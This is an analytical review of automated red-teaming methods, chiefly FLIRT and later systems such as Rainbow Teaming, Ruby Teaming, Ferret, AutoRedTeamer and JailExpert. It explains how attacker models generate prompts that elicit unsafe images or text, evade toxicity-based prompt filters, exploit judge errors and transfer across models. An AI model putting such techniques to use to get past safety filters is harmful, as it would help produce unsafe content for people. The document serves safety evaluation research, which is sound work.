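Jigsaw's toxicity score was also designed to rate comments, which Jigsaw defines as toxic if they are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. An image prompt isn't a comment in a discussion, and it can ask for something disturbing in polite words. In Jigsaw's early tests, the service also rated harmless sentences as toxic because they mentioned that someone was gay. A low-toxicity objective based on such a score would exclude prompts that merely name a group of people.

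How much this matters depends on the aim of the test. If the tester wants to know what gets past a filter based on Perspective, the test should find the filter's mistakes too. But a low Perspective score is weak evidence that a prompt would look harmless to a person.

### Scoring-LIFO and its forced replacements

The fourth rule, scoring-LIFO, lets a new attack replace only the most recently added exemplar, and only if the swap raises the list's score. The other exemplars never change, so in a list of four, three seeds remain throughout the run.

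This restriction can lead to a worse choice than ordinary scoring. In the worked example with diversity, suppose that C entered last. Ordinary scoring replaces A and raises the total from 4.00 to 4.25. Scoring-LIFO can replace only C, and it does so because that raises the total to 4.05. The list becomes A, B, N, which contains two near-copies.

A single changeable slot can also get stuck, because hardly any new attack can replace a very high-scoring one. The attacker then keeps getting the same prompt. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore added a time limit. If the list hasn't changed for four iterations in the image experiments, or five in the text experiments, the new attack replaces the most recent exemplar even if it scores lower. This is the only case in which a scoring rule in FLIRT can make the list worse, but it may be worthwhile because it gives the attacker something different to imitate.

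However, the limit counts all iterations without a change, including those where the attack failed. Against a target that resists 70% of attacks, four attacks in a row fail 24% of the time. On a well-defended model, many forced replacements would therefore result from failed attacks rather than from a high-scoring exemplar blocking the slot. Mehrabi and colleagues say only that the "new generation" takes the slot, not whether it must have succeeded. If it need not have, failed attacks can enter the list this way.

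### The list does not grow

Later papers sometimes describe FLIRT's list of example attacks as a growing collection. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) write in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that the examples start as a small human-written set and "grow" as the system discovers more attacks. They also write that FLIRT sorts the examples by a combined score of effectiveness, diversity and low toxicity.

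In the published algorithms, every new exemplar replaces an old one, so a list that starts with four prompts ends with four. The tester's log of collected attacks grows, but it is not included in the attacker model's prompt. The score determines which exemplar to replace, and the new attack takes its position, so the list is not sorted by score. Mehrabi and colleagues note that the order of examples can affect what a language model writes, but all three objectives give a list the same score in any order, so FLIRT does not search for a better one.

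Amazon's later version may work differently. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* describes a process in rounds, where a subset of the seed prompts produces a batch of new prompts and the successful ones go into the next round. It doesn't mention a fixed number of exemplars.

A fixed list can lose important prompts under some objectives, but with effectiveness or low toxicity it loses nothing that the rule could use later. A dropped prompt scored no higher than any that remained, and the lowest score on the list never falls afterwards, so the prompt could never return.

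When diversity counts toward the total, a discarded prompt can become valuable again. In the worked example, the list is N, B, C after N replaces A. The attacker then generates P, which has an effectiveness of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.8 to N but only 0.1 to B and C. The best move is to replace N with P, which raises the total from 4.25 to 4.45. A had left the list because it was nearly identical to N, and N is now gone too. If A's similarity to P is 0.5, putting A back in place of C would raise the total to 4.55. But FLIRT no longer has A as a candidate, so A can return only if the attacker happens to generate it again. In a system that draws its exemplars from a growing collection, A would still be available.

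### Diversity within the list and across the run

The diversity objective compares a new attack only with the exemplars on the current list, not with the hundreds of other attacks the run has already produced. An attack that closely resembles one from 200 iterations earlier can therefore count as new if nothing like it is currently on the list.

A varied list doesn't guarantee varied output either. Suppose the list is N, B, C and the attacker writes 100 copies of N. With a diversity weight of 1, FLIRT keeps every copy out of the list, because replacing B or C with another N would lower the total. The list's diversity stays at 2.2. But if N works reliably, all 100 copies succeed and go into the log. FLIRT doesn't penalize the attacker for writing them. The objective affects the output only indirectly, by giving the attacker more varied examples to imitate.

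FLIRT could compare each new attack with the whole log. In a run of 1,000 iterations, this would take fewer than 1,000 similarity calculations per attack, which is little computation compared with generating an image. But it would require a different rule, because the current one scores lists of exemplars and has no term for attacks outside them.

Mehrabi and colleagues report diversity figures for the whole run, but these figures are the share of prompts that are unique. Reworded near-copies therefore count as unique, even though the objective can detect near-copies within the list.

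## What FLIRT's experiments found

Mehrabi and colleagues tested FLIRT mainly on five versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. One was plain Stable Diffusion 1.4. The other four, called weak, medium, strong and max, added a mechanism, at increasing strength, that steers the image away from unsafe content during generation. The results date from 2023, and newer image models have since superseded all five, so the absolute success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

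GPT-Neo generated 1,000 attacks in each run, and Q16 and NudeNet classified the resulting images. Mehrabi and colleagues ran every method with each of three sets of seed prompts and averaged the results. Set 1 describes its scenes in detail, set 2 describes similar scenes in fewer words, and set 3 is unrelated to the other two. Most follow-up tests used only set 1.

For comparison, the experiments also included stochastic few-shot generation, which draws its examples from a fixed pool. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate followed by the share of unique prompts, both in percent. The scoring rule's only objective was effectiveness.

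| Target | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | Last-in-first-out | First-in-first-out | Stochastic few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.2 / 57.1 | 69.7 / 97.3 | 63.1 / 94.2 | 54.2 / 40.3 | 33.6 / 97.8 |
| Weak | 79.4 / 71.6 | 68.2 / 97.1 | 61.3 / 96.6 | 61.6 / 46.9 | 34.4 / 97.3 |
| Medium | 90.8 / 30.8 | 56.3 / 95.1 | 49.8 / 96.8 | 54.7 / 66.8 | 23.9 / 98.7 |
| Strong | 84.6 / 38.1 | 41.8 / 91.9 | 38.8 / 96.3 | 67.3 / 33.3 | 18.6 / 99.1 |
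| Max | 41.0 / 88.8 | 34.6 / 96.8 | 33.3 / 97.2 | 46.7 / 47.3 | 14.1 / 98.0 |

Scoring had the highest success rate on four of the five targets, and few-shot generation had the lowest on all five. But scoring's best result, 90.8%, came against a protected model, and only 30.8% of the prompts in those runs were unique. An attacker can reach a high success rate even against a fairly well-protected model by repeating one reliable prompt.

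On the max variant, first-in-first-out beat scoring, 46.7% to 41.0%. That gap is small compared with the variation across the three seed sets, which had a standard deviation of 21.4 points for first-in-first-out and 11.9 for scoring. The other standard deviations in the table ranged from 1.9 to 31.5 points, so many of the smaller gaps between methods could easily be due to chance.

### Counting distinct successes

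A developer fixing a model has little use for the same attack twice. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report how many *different* prompts succeeded, but their two percentages put limits on it. Let *S* be the success rate, *U* the share of unique prompts, and *D* the number of distinct successful prompts divided by the number of prompts generated. Then

$$S + U - 1 \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min(S, U)$$

The number of distinct successes has an upper limit because it can't exceed the total number of successes or the number of distinct prompts. On plain Stable Diffusion, the scoring strategy produced 571 distinct prompts per 1,000, so it found at most 571 distinct successes per 1,000.

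Scoring-LIFO had 697 successes per 1,000 prompts, and 27 of its prompts repeated an earlier one. It therefore found at least 670 distinct successes, even if all 27 repeats succeeded. The method with the highest success rate found fewer distinct successes than scoring-LIFO.

| Target | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | Last-in-first-out | Stochastic few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 423–571 | 670–697 | 573–631 | 314–336 |
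| Weak | 510–716 | 653–682 | 579–613 | 317–344 |
| Medium | 216–308 | 514–563 | 466–498 | 226–239 |
| Strong | 227–381 | 337–418 | 351–388 | 177–186 |
| Max | 298–410 | 314–346 | 305–333 | 121–141 |

Scoring-LIFO certainly beat scoring on the plain and medium variants. On the other three, the ranges overlap, so either method could have found more. Scoring may not have beaten few-shot generation on the medium variant, although scoring's success rate was almost four times as high.

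This calculation assumes that "unique" means distinct, so that a prompt written five times counts once. If it means that a prompt appeared only once in the run, the 57.1% excludes repeated prompts. The other 429 outputs could then contain up to 214 more distinct prompts. That would raise scoring's upper limit on plain Stable Diffusion to 785 and leave the comparison undecided. Under either reading, the limits don't account for near-copies.

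### Trading success for variety

When Mehrabi and colleagues added the diversity objective to the scoring rule and raised its weight, the share of unique prompts rose and the success rate fell.

A run with a lower success rate can still produce more distinct successes. If a higher weight gave 750 successes and 900 distinct prompts per 1,000 (invented figures), the run would contain at least 650 distinct successes, compared with at most 571 for the original scoring rule on plain Stable Diffusion.

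The attacker model also affects how often prompts repeat. When Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter model, replaced GPT-Neo, scoring succeeded 76.4% of the time on the strong variant, and 97.3% of its prompts were unique. It therefore found at least 737 distinct successes, compared with at most 419 for scoring-LIFO in the same test. On the max variant, Falcon's success rate was almost the same, 77.1%, but only 34.0% of its prompts were unique. Scoring therefore found at most 340 distinct successes, fewer than the 366 or more found by first-in-first-out. These Falcon results, which come from seed set 1 only, suggest that the scoring rule doesn't always cause repetition, but that a tester can't count on avoiding it.

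### Attacks that read as harmless

Mehrabi and colleagues added the low-toxicity objective to test whether FLIRT could find attacks that would pass a prompt filter. They counted a prompt as toxic if Perspective API scored it at 0.5 or above.

| Target | Toxic prompts, without → with the objective | Attack success rate, without → with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.7% → 6.7% | 93.2% → 53.6% |
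| Weak | 43.6% → 0.0% | 84.7% → 98.2% |
| Medium | 11.5% → 0.4% | 82.0% → 72.7% |
| Strong | 1.2% → 0.5% | 86.8% → 70.0% |
| Max | 18.8% → 1.8% | 36.2% → 21.6% |

The relevant count for a prompt filter is the number of successful attacks that score as non-toxic. Without the objective, the attacker wrote only 173 non-toxic prompts per 1,000 against the plain model, so at most 173 non-toxic attacks succeeded. With the objective, 536 attacks succeeded and only 67 prompts were toxic, so at least 469 of the successful attacks were non-toxic. The objective cut the success rate by more than a third but at least doubled the number of successful attacks that a Perspective-based filter would let through.

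On the strong variant, adding the objective had the opposite effect. Almost none of the original prompts were toxic, so at least 856 non-toxic attacks per 1,000 already succeeded, and the objective reduced that to 700 at most. A tester should therefore check how toxic the ordinary attacks are before adding a penalty for toxicity.

The rise in success on the weak variant, from 84.7% to 98.2%, is harder to interpret because each figure comes from a single seed set and Mehrabi and colleagues don't report the share of unique prompts for this test. The 982 successes could be hundreds of different attacks or a handful of prompts repeated many times. But even one reliable prompt with a low toxicity score is enough to get past a filter that checks only the prompt.

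People can write such prompts too. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) collected prompts from volunteers who tried to get unsafe images from harmless-looking requests. In 805 cases involving sexual content, text classifiers flagged about 15% of the prompts, while image classifiers flagged 99% of the images. In 259 cases involving violence, the figures were 32% and 56%. In the much smaller groups of hateful and biased images, the text classifiers flagged more than the image classifiers did.

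Stable Diffusion has a built-in filter that compares each image with a list of unsafe concepts and blocks close matches. Turning it on lowered scoring's success rate only from 93.2% to 86.3% on the plain model, but from 86.8% to 55.0% on the strong variant. The filter mainly targets sexual content, and in *Adversarial Nibbler* it flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked as unsafe. FLIRT's judge also counts violent images as unsafe, so the attacker could probably still succeed with those.

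The filter test also produced the most repetition. On the weak variant, first-in-first-out succeeded 80.9% of the time, but only 5.8% of its prompts were unique. At most 58 different prompts accounted for more than 800 successes.

### How much depends on the seeds

FLIRT's results depend heavily on its seed prompts. On plain Stable Diffusion, the scoring strategy succeeded 93.2% of the time with set 1 and 69.5% with the less detailed set 2. The average across all three sets was 85.2%, so the rate for set 3 was about 92.9%. When Mehrabi and colleagues kept set 1's instruction but shortened its example prompts, the success rate was 79.3%. Detailed seeds therefore accounted for about 14 percentage points of the gap between sets 1 and 2, and the wording of the instruction for about 10.

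The experiments also varied how many of the four seed prompts made plain Stable Diffusion produce an unsafe image. When none did, scoring and scoring-LIFO still succeeded more than 40% of the time. When two did, scoring succeeded more than 90% of the time. A tester therefore doesn't need a full set of working attacks to start. But the run with no unsafe seeds still had help from an instruction to generate violent and inappropriate prompts, and from some seeds that hinted at violence.

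FLIRT had two advantages over stochastic few-shot generation, human-written seeds and a feedback loop, and the main experiment doesn't separate them. Few-shot generation used the same instructions but drew its examples from prompts that GPT-Neo had written without any human examples. Much of FLIRT's lead could come from its seeds. When it started from seeds that didn't work, it reached "more than 40%", not far above few-shot generation's average of 33.6%. Last-in-first-out, which keeps three human seeds in the prompt throughout, reached 63.1% on the plain model. Running GPT-Neo for 1,000 iterations on the original four seeds, without updating them, would show how much the feedback loop adds.

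However, the attacks were more than reworded seeds. Mehrabi and colleagues measured each attack's overlap with its closest seed using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Many attacks overlapped little with any seed, while 1,000 prompts made by mechanically editing the seeds, for example by swapping words or deleting sentences, stayed close to the originals. The test does not compare attacks with each other, so a new prompt repeated hundreds of times would count as different from the seeds each time.

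### Attacks that work on more than one model

Mehrabi and colleagues took the successful attacks found with the scoring strategy on each model and tried them on the other four. Of the prompts that had worked on plain Stable Diffusion, 93.8% also worked on the weak variant, 84.6% on medium, 72.1% on strong and 54.7% on max. Of the prompts that had worked on the strong variant, 99.4% also worked on the plain model.

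These figures suggest that attacks on the max variant may succeed more often if they are first developed on a weakly protected model, where the attacker gets more successes to learn from. Scoring succeeded on the plain model 93.2% of the time, and 54.7% of those successes also worked on max, which gives about 51% of all the prompts written. Attacking max directly from the same seeds succeeded 36.2% of the time. The 51% figure assumes that the transfer results count repeated prompts each time they appear. If they do, a few prompts that the attacker repeated often could account for much of the result.

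The protected models are also versions of Stable Diffusion, so the test gives little evidence about transfer to an unrelated image generator.

### What random label errors leave untested

In attacks on plain Stable Diffusion, scoring's success rate was 93.2%. It fell to 89.0% when Mehrabi and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the judge's labels, to 87.9% when they flipped 10%, and to 77.6% when they flipped 20%.

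Even that decline may not be real. If the reported rates were counted using the flipped labels, a true success rate *p* would appear as

$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

where *ε* is the share of labels flipped. With *p* fixed at 93.2%, the expected figures are 88.9%, 84.6% and 75.9%, close to the published ones. The few-shot results fit the same explanation. Few-shot generation's success rate *rose* from 36.7% with 5% of labels flipped to 40.5% with 20%, and worse feedback is unlikely to produce better attacks. But a constant true rate of 35% would appear as 36.5% and then 41%.

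The scoring rule may also have been partly protected from the flips, because it ranks attacks by the classifiers' probabilities rather than their yes-or-no labels. If only the labels were flipped, a harmless image wrongly labelled "unsafe" would still have a low score and would rarely displace a strong exemplar.

First-in-first-out has no such protection, and its results went from 39.0% to 72.6% and then down to 39.6% as the noise increased. The jump in the middle more likely reflects large differences between runs than the effect of noise alone. This is another reason for caution about the tests that used only one seed set.

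Real classifiers make systematic errors as well as random ones. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) checked image classifiers, including Q16 and NudeNet, against human labels on about 10,000 images. On average, the classifiers did fairly well on sexual and shocking images, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) close to 0.8, but they scored below 0.6 on hate, harassment and self-harm. FLIRT's seeds were meant to cover all of these categories. NudeNet, which was trained on real photographs, also did worse on AI-generated images, where artistic styles and grid layouts can mislead classifiers.

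If a judge often mistakes a certain style of harmless painting for violence, prompts for such paintings will score high, enter the exemplar list and lead to more prompts like them. A better test than randomly flipping the judge's verdicts would be to make the judge consistently wrong about one recognizable kind of harmless image and measure how often the attacker produces it.

Systematic errors can also distort comparisons between attack methods. In *Prompting4Debugging* (2023), people checked every image that the classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, had flagged. The false-alarm rate was significantly higher for the baseline attacks than for the paper's own method, especially for unusual images. Mehrabi and colleagues' success rates could hide similar differences, since FLIRT's update rules produced quite different sets of prompts.

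### FLIRT on newer image models

Later researchers have used FLIRT as a baseline for their own attacks, usually in its scoring version. Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, tested it mainly on eliciting nudity. It succeeded 51.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 36.1% on Stable Diffusion 3. Against an older model with three defences combined, the rate was 5.7%, and on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 it was zero. The DALL-E 3 test used only ten starting prompts, but an attacker that Cao and colleagues had trained succeeded 31.3% of the time on the same model.

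In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) gave FLIRT a newer attacker model and changed its scoring to favor harmless-looking prompts. An attack counted as successful only if the prompt passed OpenAI's moderation filter and the judge flagged at least one of three images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the success rate was 50.1% with Google's Gemma 3 as the judge, 43.4% with LLaVA Guard, and 1.3% with Google's SafeSearch. SafeSearch covers fewer kinds of content and flags images conservatively, so its low figure doesn't mean the other two judges were wrong. The attack's success rate depends on what counts as unsafe.

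Success rates were much lower when judged by human reviewers than by Gemma or LLaVA Guard. Three people reviewed samples of each method's prompts and images and judged whether the prompt seemed harmless and the image harmful. For FLIRT, a majority saw a success in 6% of cases on one protected version of Stable Diffusion, 4% on another and 5% on a newer model called FLUX. The rates based on Gemma's labels were 33%, 30% and 49% on the same models. Errors by the automated judges may not explain the whole gap, because the reviewers may also have rejected prompts that the moderation filter let through. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. On FLUX, at least one reviewer saw a success in 30.5% of cases, but all three did in only 0.6%.

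Other comparisons of image judges show similarly large gaps. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), three safety checkers agreed with human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the same 400 images. In *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), one set of attacks had a success rate of 12.5% when judged by Q16 (one of FLIRT's original judges) and 1.5% when judged by Stable Diffusion's filter.

### Attacking a text model

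In a final experiment, Mehrabi and colleagues used FLIRT to attack a language model, starting from a new set of seed questions they wrote for the test. GPT-Neo was both the attacker and the target, and the TOXIGEN classifier checked the replies for toxic language.

| Method | Toxic replies | Unique prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring-LIFO | 52.4% | 95.3% |
| Scoring | 50.9% | 84.8% |
| Last-in-first-out | 46.2% | 94.4% |
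| First-in-first-out | 38.8% | 93.8% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 9.9% | 100.0% |

All four FLIRT rules far outperformed few-shot generation, which Perez and colleagues designed to attack language models. Here too, only FLIRT started with human-written seeds. The 1.5-point difference between scoring-LIFO and scoring is too small to rank them from one seed set.

GPT-Neo had no safety training. It continues whatever text it receives, so an offensive question can easily lead to an offensive reply, and the attacker has no refusals to overcome. The experiment shows that FLIRT can find prompts that produce toxic text, but not that it can jailbreak a model trained to refuse. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* describes how Amazon later used its adapted version of FLIRT on the Nova models, including in longer conversations and several languages. The GPT-Neo results give no basis for predicting how often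 attacks on models like Nova would succeed.

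## Attack collections that grow: Rainbow Teaming and later systems

FLIRT's prompt holds a few exemplars, and each new one replaces an old one. Later systems keep a larger collection outside the prompt and show the attacker model a small part of it at a time. This keeps old attacks available, but the system must select which ones to show, and a large collection may still lack variety.

Researchers have organized these collections as a grid of categories, as a library of attack methods, and as a record of how often each past attack worked.

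### One attack per cell

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) took its grid from MAP-Elites, a search algorithm published in 2015 that sorts solutions into cells by their features and keeps the best one found for each cell. A mediocre attack can therefore keep its place if it is the best in its cell, whereas FLIRT's scoring rule would drop it once enough stronger attacks appeared.

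The grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as slang and role play. That makes 100 cells. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent attack from the grid, with every attack equally likely. It also picks a destination cell, favoring cells whose current attack is weak.
2. The attacker model rewrites the parent to fit the destination's risk category, then rewrites the result to fit its attack style.
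3. A filter discards the new attack if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. The target answers the new attack. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the attack already in the cell and decides which is more harmful.
5. If the new attack wins, it replaces the old one.

The rule for picking a destination mirrors the one that Perez and colleagues used to pick exemplars. If *F*(*z*) is the probability, according to a safety classifier called Llama Guard, that the attack in cell *z* produced an unsafe answer, then

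$$P(z) \propto e^{-F(z)/T}$$

with *T* = 0.1. The minus sign sends attempts to the weakest cells. If 90 cells score 0.9 and ten score 0.2, those ten receive about 99% of the attempts. (The published pseudocode leaves out the minus sign, which would favor the strongest cells, but the accompanying text describes a bias towards weak ones.)

The attacker model still learns from examples in its prompt, but most of them never change. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote a separate set of examples for each attack style, showing how to rewrite a prompt in that style. The collection supplies only the parent prompt, which the attacker rewrites instead of imitating.

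To test whether old attacks help, Rainbow Teaming compares the full method with one version that writes every attack from scratch and another that rewrites attacks only within their own cell. The full method beat both, so an attack that works in one category is apparently a useful starting point for another. Reusing earlier examples also helped in a harmless application, a search for trivia questions that a model gets wrong. The system filled 97% of the grid's cells when it had access to earlier questions and 90% when it did not.

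### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

FLIRT ranks attacks by score, so once an attack reaches the maximum score, no later attack can do better. A judge that compares two answers can still find one worse than the other, even when both would get the maximum score.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version that kept whichever attack had the higher Llama Guard probability. Its attacks succeeded more often according to Llama Guard but less often according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's errors. Replacements also became rare once the probabilities approached 1, while the version with pairwise comparisons kept replacing attacks.

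### What a 92% success rate means here

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked against two of Meta's small safety-trained models, Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and that 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

These rates cover only the 100 attacks left at the end of a run. Each iteration processes a batch of 16 or 32 prompts, so a run produces between 32,000 and 64,000 candidates. FLIRT's success rates count every attack in a run. A system could fail 99% of the time and still finish with a grid in which every attack works, so the two kinds of rate aren't comparable.

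The attacks transferred unevenly between models. Of those developed against Llama 2-chat 7B, 64% also worked on Mistral 7B, but only 1% of those developed against Mistral worked on Llama 2. FLIRT's results had suggested practicing on a weakly protected model before attacking a better protected one, but that may work only when the two models are closely related, as the versions of Stable Diffusion were.

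Samvelyan and colleagues also used the attacks for safety training. They built 15 grids of attacks against Llama 2-chat 7B, paired the attacks from 12 of them with refusals, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs. The success rate of attacks from the other three grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the attacks in the new grid worked, so the test with old attacks had greatly overstated the model's safety.

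### A full grid can still repeat itself

The categories overlap, so one prompt can fit several cells, and without the wording filter the search copied its most effective prompts from cell to cell. In that setting, 99% of the attacks in the grid succeeded, but their self-BLEU was 0.79, meaning that much of their wording was the same. With the filter, 92% of attacks succeeded and self-BLEU fell to 0.42.

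The filter rejected about 24% of new prompts. It compares each prompt only with its parent, so near-copies with different parents can still occupy different cells.

A grid of 100 cells also never holds more than 100 attacks. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes this limit by letting a cell keep every prompt that meets its standard. This makes the collection larger, but the grid does not ensure that attacks within the same cell differ from each other.

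### A memory for each cell

In Rainbow Teaming, once an attack is replaced in its cell, it is never shown to the attacker model again. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives each cell a memory of its last three winning attacks. A language model adds a short critique of how well each attack drew out the intended kind of harm. The attacker model's input includes this memory when it rewrites a prompt for that cell. Once the memory is full, each new winner replaces the oldest, as in a small version of FLIRT's first-in-first-out list.

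The memory raised the share of successful attacks in the grid from 54% to 74% against Llama 2-chat 7B. Two of the eleven risk categories, privacy and specialized advice, account for more than half of the gain.

Toh and colleagues also report better diversity. Shannon's evenness index rose from 0.89 to 0.95, and Simpson's diversity index from 0.87 to 0.90. Simpson's index is

$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

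where *pᵢ* is the share of all successes that fall in risk category *i*. With eleven categories it can't exceed 1 − 1/11, or 0.91, so Ruby Teaming is close to the maximum. But both indices measure only how evenly the successes are spread across risk categories. A grid filled with copies of one attack that worked in every category would get a perfect score.

A longer memory didn't always help. After 1,000 iterations, the success rate was 62% with two remembered attacks, 65% with three and 49% with four. There is no obvious reason why a fourth example would lower the rate so much, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

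The baseline in this comparison was also weak. Toh and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results. They attribute this mainly to their attacker model, which had 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. It is unclear whether the memory would help a stronger attacker as much.

A finished grid can supply seeds for other methods. Toh and colleagues had GPT-4 write variations on the 81 successful attacks in their grid, and 61% of the 271 new prompts worked. This could help a system such as FLIRT, whose results depend heavily on its seeds.

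### Ranking several candidates

Rainbow Teaming writes one candidate at a time for a cell. Pala, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Ferret*, had the attacker write several, then added two steps. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, discards candidates that don't match the cell's risk category. A scoring model ranks the rest, and the best one replaces the current attack if it scores higher. (Ferret is unrelated to FERRET, the later system in which Mehrabi and colleagues extend attacks into whole conversations.)

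Pala and colleagues tried several scoring models, including Llama Guard 2 itself and a reward model they trained on 24,000 pairs of attacks, each labelled with the more harmful of the two. The attacker model needed no training in either case.

The table gives the share of attacks in the final grid that succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B. Llama Guard 2 counts an attack as a success only if the answer violates the cell's own risk category, while GPT-4 counts any unsafe answer.

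| Method | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% |
| Rainbow Teaming with the category filter | 89% | 81% |
| Ferret, scored by Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% |
| Ferret, scored by the reward model | 95% | 95% |

Pala and colleagues emphasize the improvement from 49% to 95%. The category filter alone accounts for 40 of those 46 points because, by GPT-4's judgments, nearly all of Rainbow Teaming's attacks already produced unsafe answers, but often of the wrong kind for their cell. Ferret mainly put more attacks in the right cells, rather than making many more of them work. Against Llama 3-Instruct 8B, plain Rainbow Teaming even scored a point higher than Ferret when GPT-4 was the judge, at 90% to 89%.

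In Rainbow Teaming, the label on a cell describes what the attacker model was asked to write. With a small attacker model, the actual text can be quite different, so the grid may be an inaccurate map of the target model's weaknesses.

The version scored by Llama Guard 2 reached 100% according to the same classifier but only 78% according to GPT-4. This is another case in which the search favored attacks that its own judge misclassified.

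Ranking candidates also saved time. Ferret with the reward model took 112 minutes to reach 75% success, compared with 202 for Rainbow Teaming with the category filter. The gap was smaller at 90% success, which Ferret reached in 299 minutes and Rainbow Teaming in 352.

### Categories that nobody named

A grid makes the search visit every cell, which is a stronger guarantee than FLIRT's diversity objective gives. But people choose the cells before the search starts, so the guarantee covers only the categories they chose. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future systems might discover categories automatically.

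The system can even find an attack of an unlisted kind and then lose it. Suppose a grid has only two attack styles, A and B. The attacker model tries to write an attack in style A but produces N, which works in a third way. The system files N under A, because Rainbow Teaming doesn't check the style and Ferret's filter checks only the risk category. Later, a more harmful attack in style A replaces N. The grid is still full, but it has lost its only example of the third style.

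Microsoft's preparations for Tay are a real example of an incomplete list. A grid built from them might well have had no cell for the kind of abuse that led Microsoft to shut the chatbot down.

The choice of axes also determines what "full coverage" means. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied their method to cybersecurity, they used ten attack tactics and ten ranges of prompt length. Filling that grid requires prompts in all ten length ranges, which is probably not the variety a developer cares about most. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* uses strategy type and encoding method as its axes instead. Coverage figures from these two grids can't be compared.

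### A library that adds methods from research papers

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection that can gain new kinds of attack after the search has started. The collection stores methods instead of finished prompts. Each method is a short program that changes a test prompt in a particular way, so one entry can produce attacks on any topic.

The library starts with four methods designed by people. An AI agent then searches for recent papers on jailbreaking and rates each one for novelty, difference from the methods already in the library, and reported success. It writes code for the promising methods and for some new combinations of their ideas. Each program must then succeed at least 30% of the time on a small set of harmful requests, or the agent revises it. In the main experiment, the agent added eight methods, for a total of twelve.

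To choose a method for a test prompt, another language model looks up similar past cases and what worked on them. It also receives each method's success rate, cost and number of uses, and a record of which sequences of methods have worked well. It is instructed to balance proven combinations against methods it has seldom tried.

Variety therefore depends on a model's judgment, both when a method enters the library and when the system selects one. Unlike a grid, the library has no place reserved for methods that rarely succeed. The 30% threshold may also reduce variety, because a method that exploits an unusual weakness could fail in most trials and still be the only way to find that weakness.

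Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Their comparison included Rainbow Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier system that discovers its own attack strategies.

| Target | AutoRedTeamer | AutoDAN-Turbo | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 67% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 76% | 16% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96% | 96% | 71% |
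| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 2% | 0% |

AutoRedTeamer's clearest advantage was against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although a single fixed prompt written by a human expert reached 14% on that model. All four target models are now old.

Rainbow Teaming did far worse here than in its own paper, largely because the task is different. HarmBench requires the target to fulfil a specific request, while Rainbow Teaming looks for any unsafe answer within a category. Samvelyan and colleagues had warned that their method is less likely to produce a prompt for a specific behavior. When they tried it on 100 specific requests, it succeeded on 41 according to Llama Guard, but only 7 according to HarmBench's classifier.

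Zhou and colleagues also tested parts of the library separately on Llama 3.1 70B. The system succeeded 78% of the time with only the methods the agent had added and 75% with only the four original ones. For the full library, they report 82% in their table and 86% in their text. With 240 requests, a four-point gap could easily be chance, and even a seven-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

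The 78% suggests that an agent can collect and implement published attack methods on its own, which saves a tester work. It doesn't show that the system could do without human attack research, because several of the agent's methods came from published papers, so people had designed those too.

*AgenticRed* (2026) stores entire red-teaming systems in an archive. A language model studies these systems and writes new ones, and only the best performers of each generation join the archive. Each generation also passes on a record of successful and failed prompts.

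### Counting successes and failures

JailExpert keeps a detailed history of individual attacks. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, represent each one as

$$e = (I,\ J,\ A,\ s,\ f)$$

where *I* is the original request, *J* is the full attack prompt, *A* is the pattern that turned *I* into *J*, and *s* and *f* are the numbers of successes and failures. The first records came from running four existing attack methods.

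JailExpert groups these records by type of attack without relying on a list of types. It uses an embedding model, Φ, to calculate what Wang and colleagues call semantic drift:

$$\Delta = \Phi(J) - \Phi(I)$$

Subtracting the request's vector should remove most of its topic and leave the effect of the attack pattern. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two invented ones are enough to show the idea:

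| Attack | Request | Full prompt | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.2, 1.9) | (0.2, 0.9) |

The full prompts are quite far apart, with a cosine distance of 0.32, because they concern different topics. Their drifts are identical, so JailExpert would put A and B in the same group. A change of topic can look like a new attack when measured by ordinary embedding distance, and drift is meant to prevent this. Drift can also reveal an unnamed type of attack if the record already contains some examples of it.

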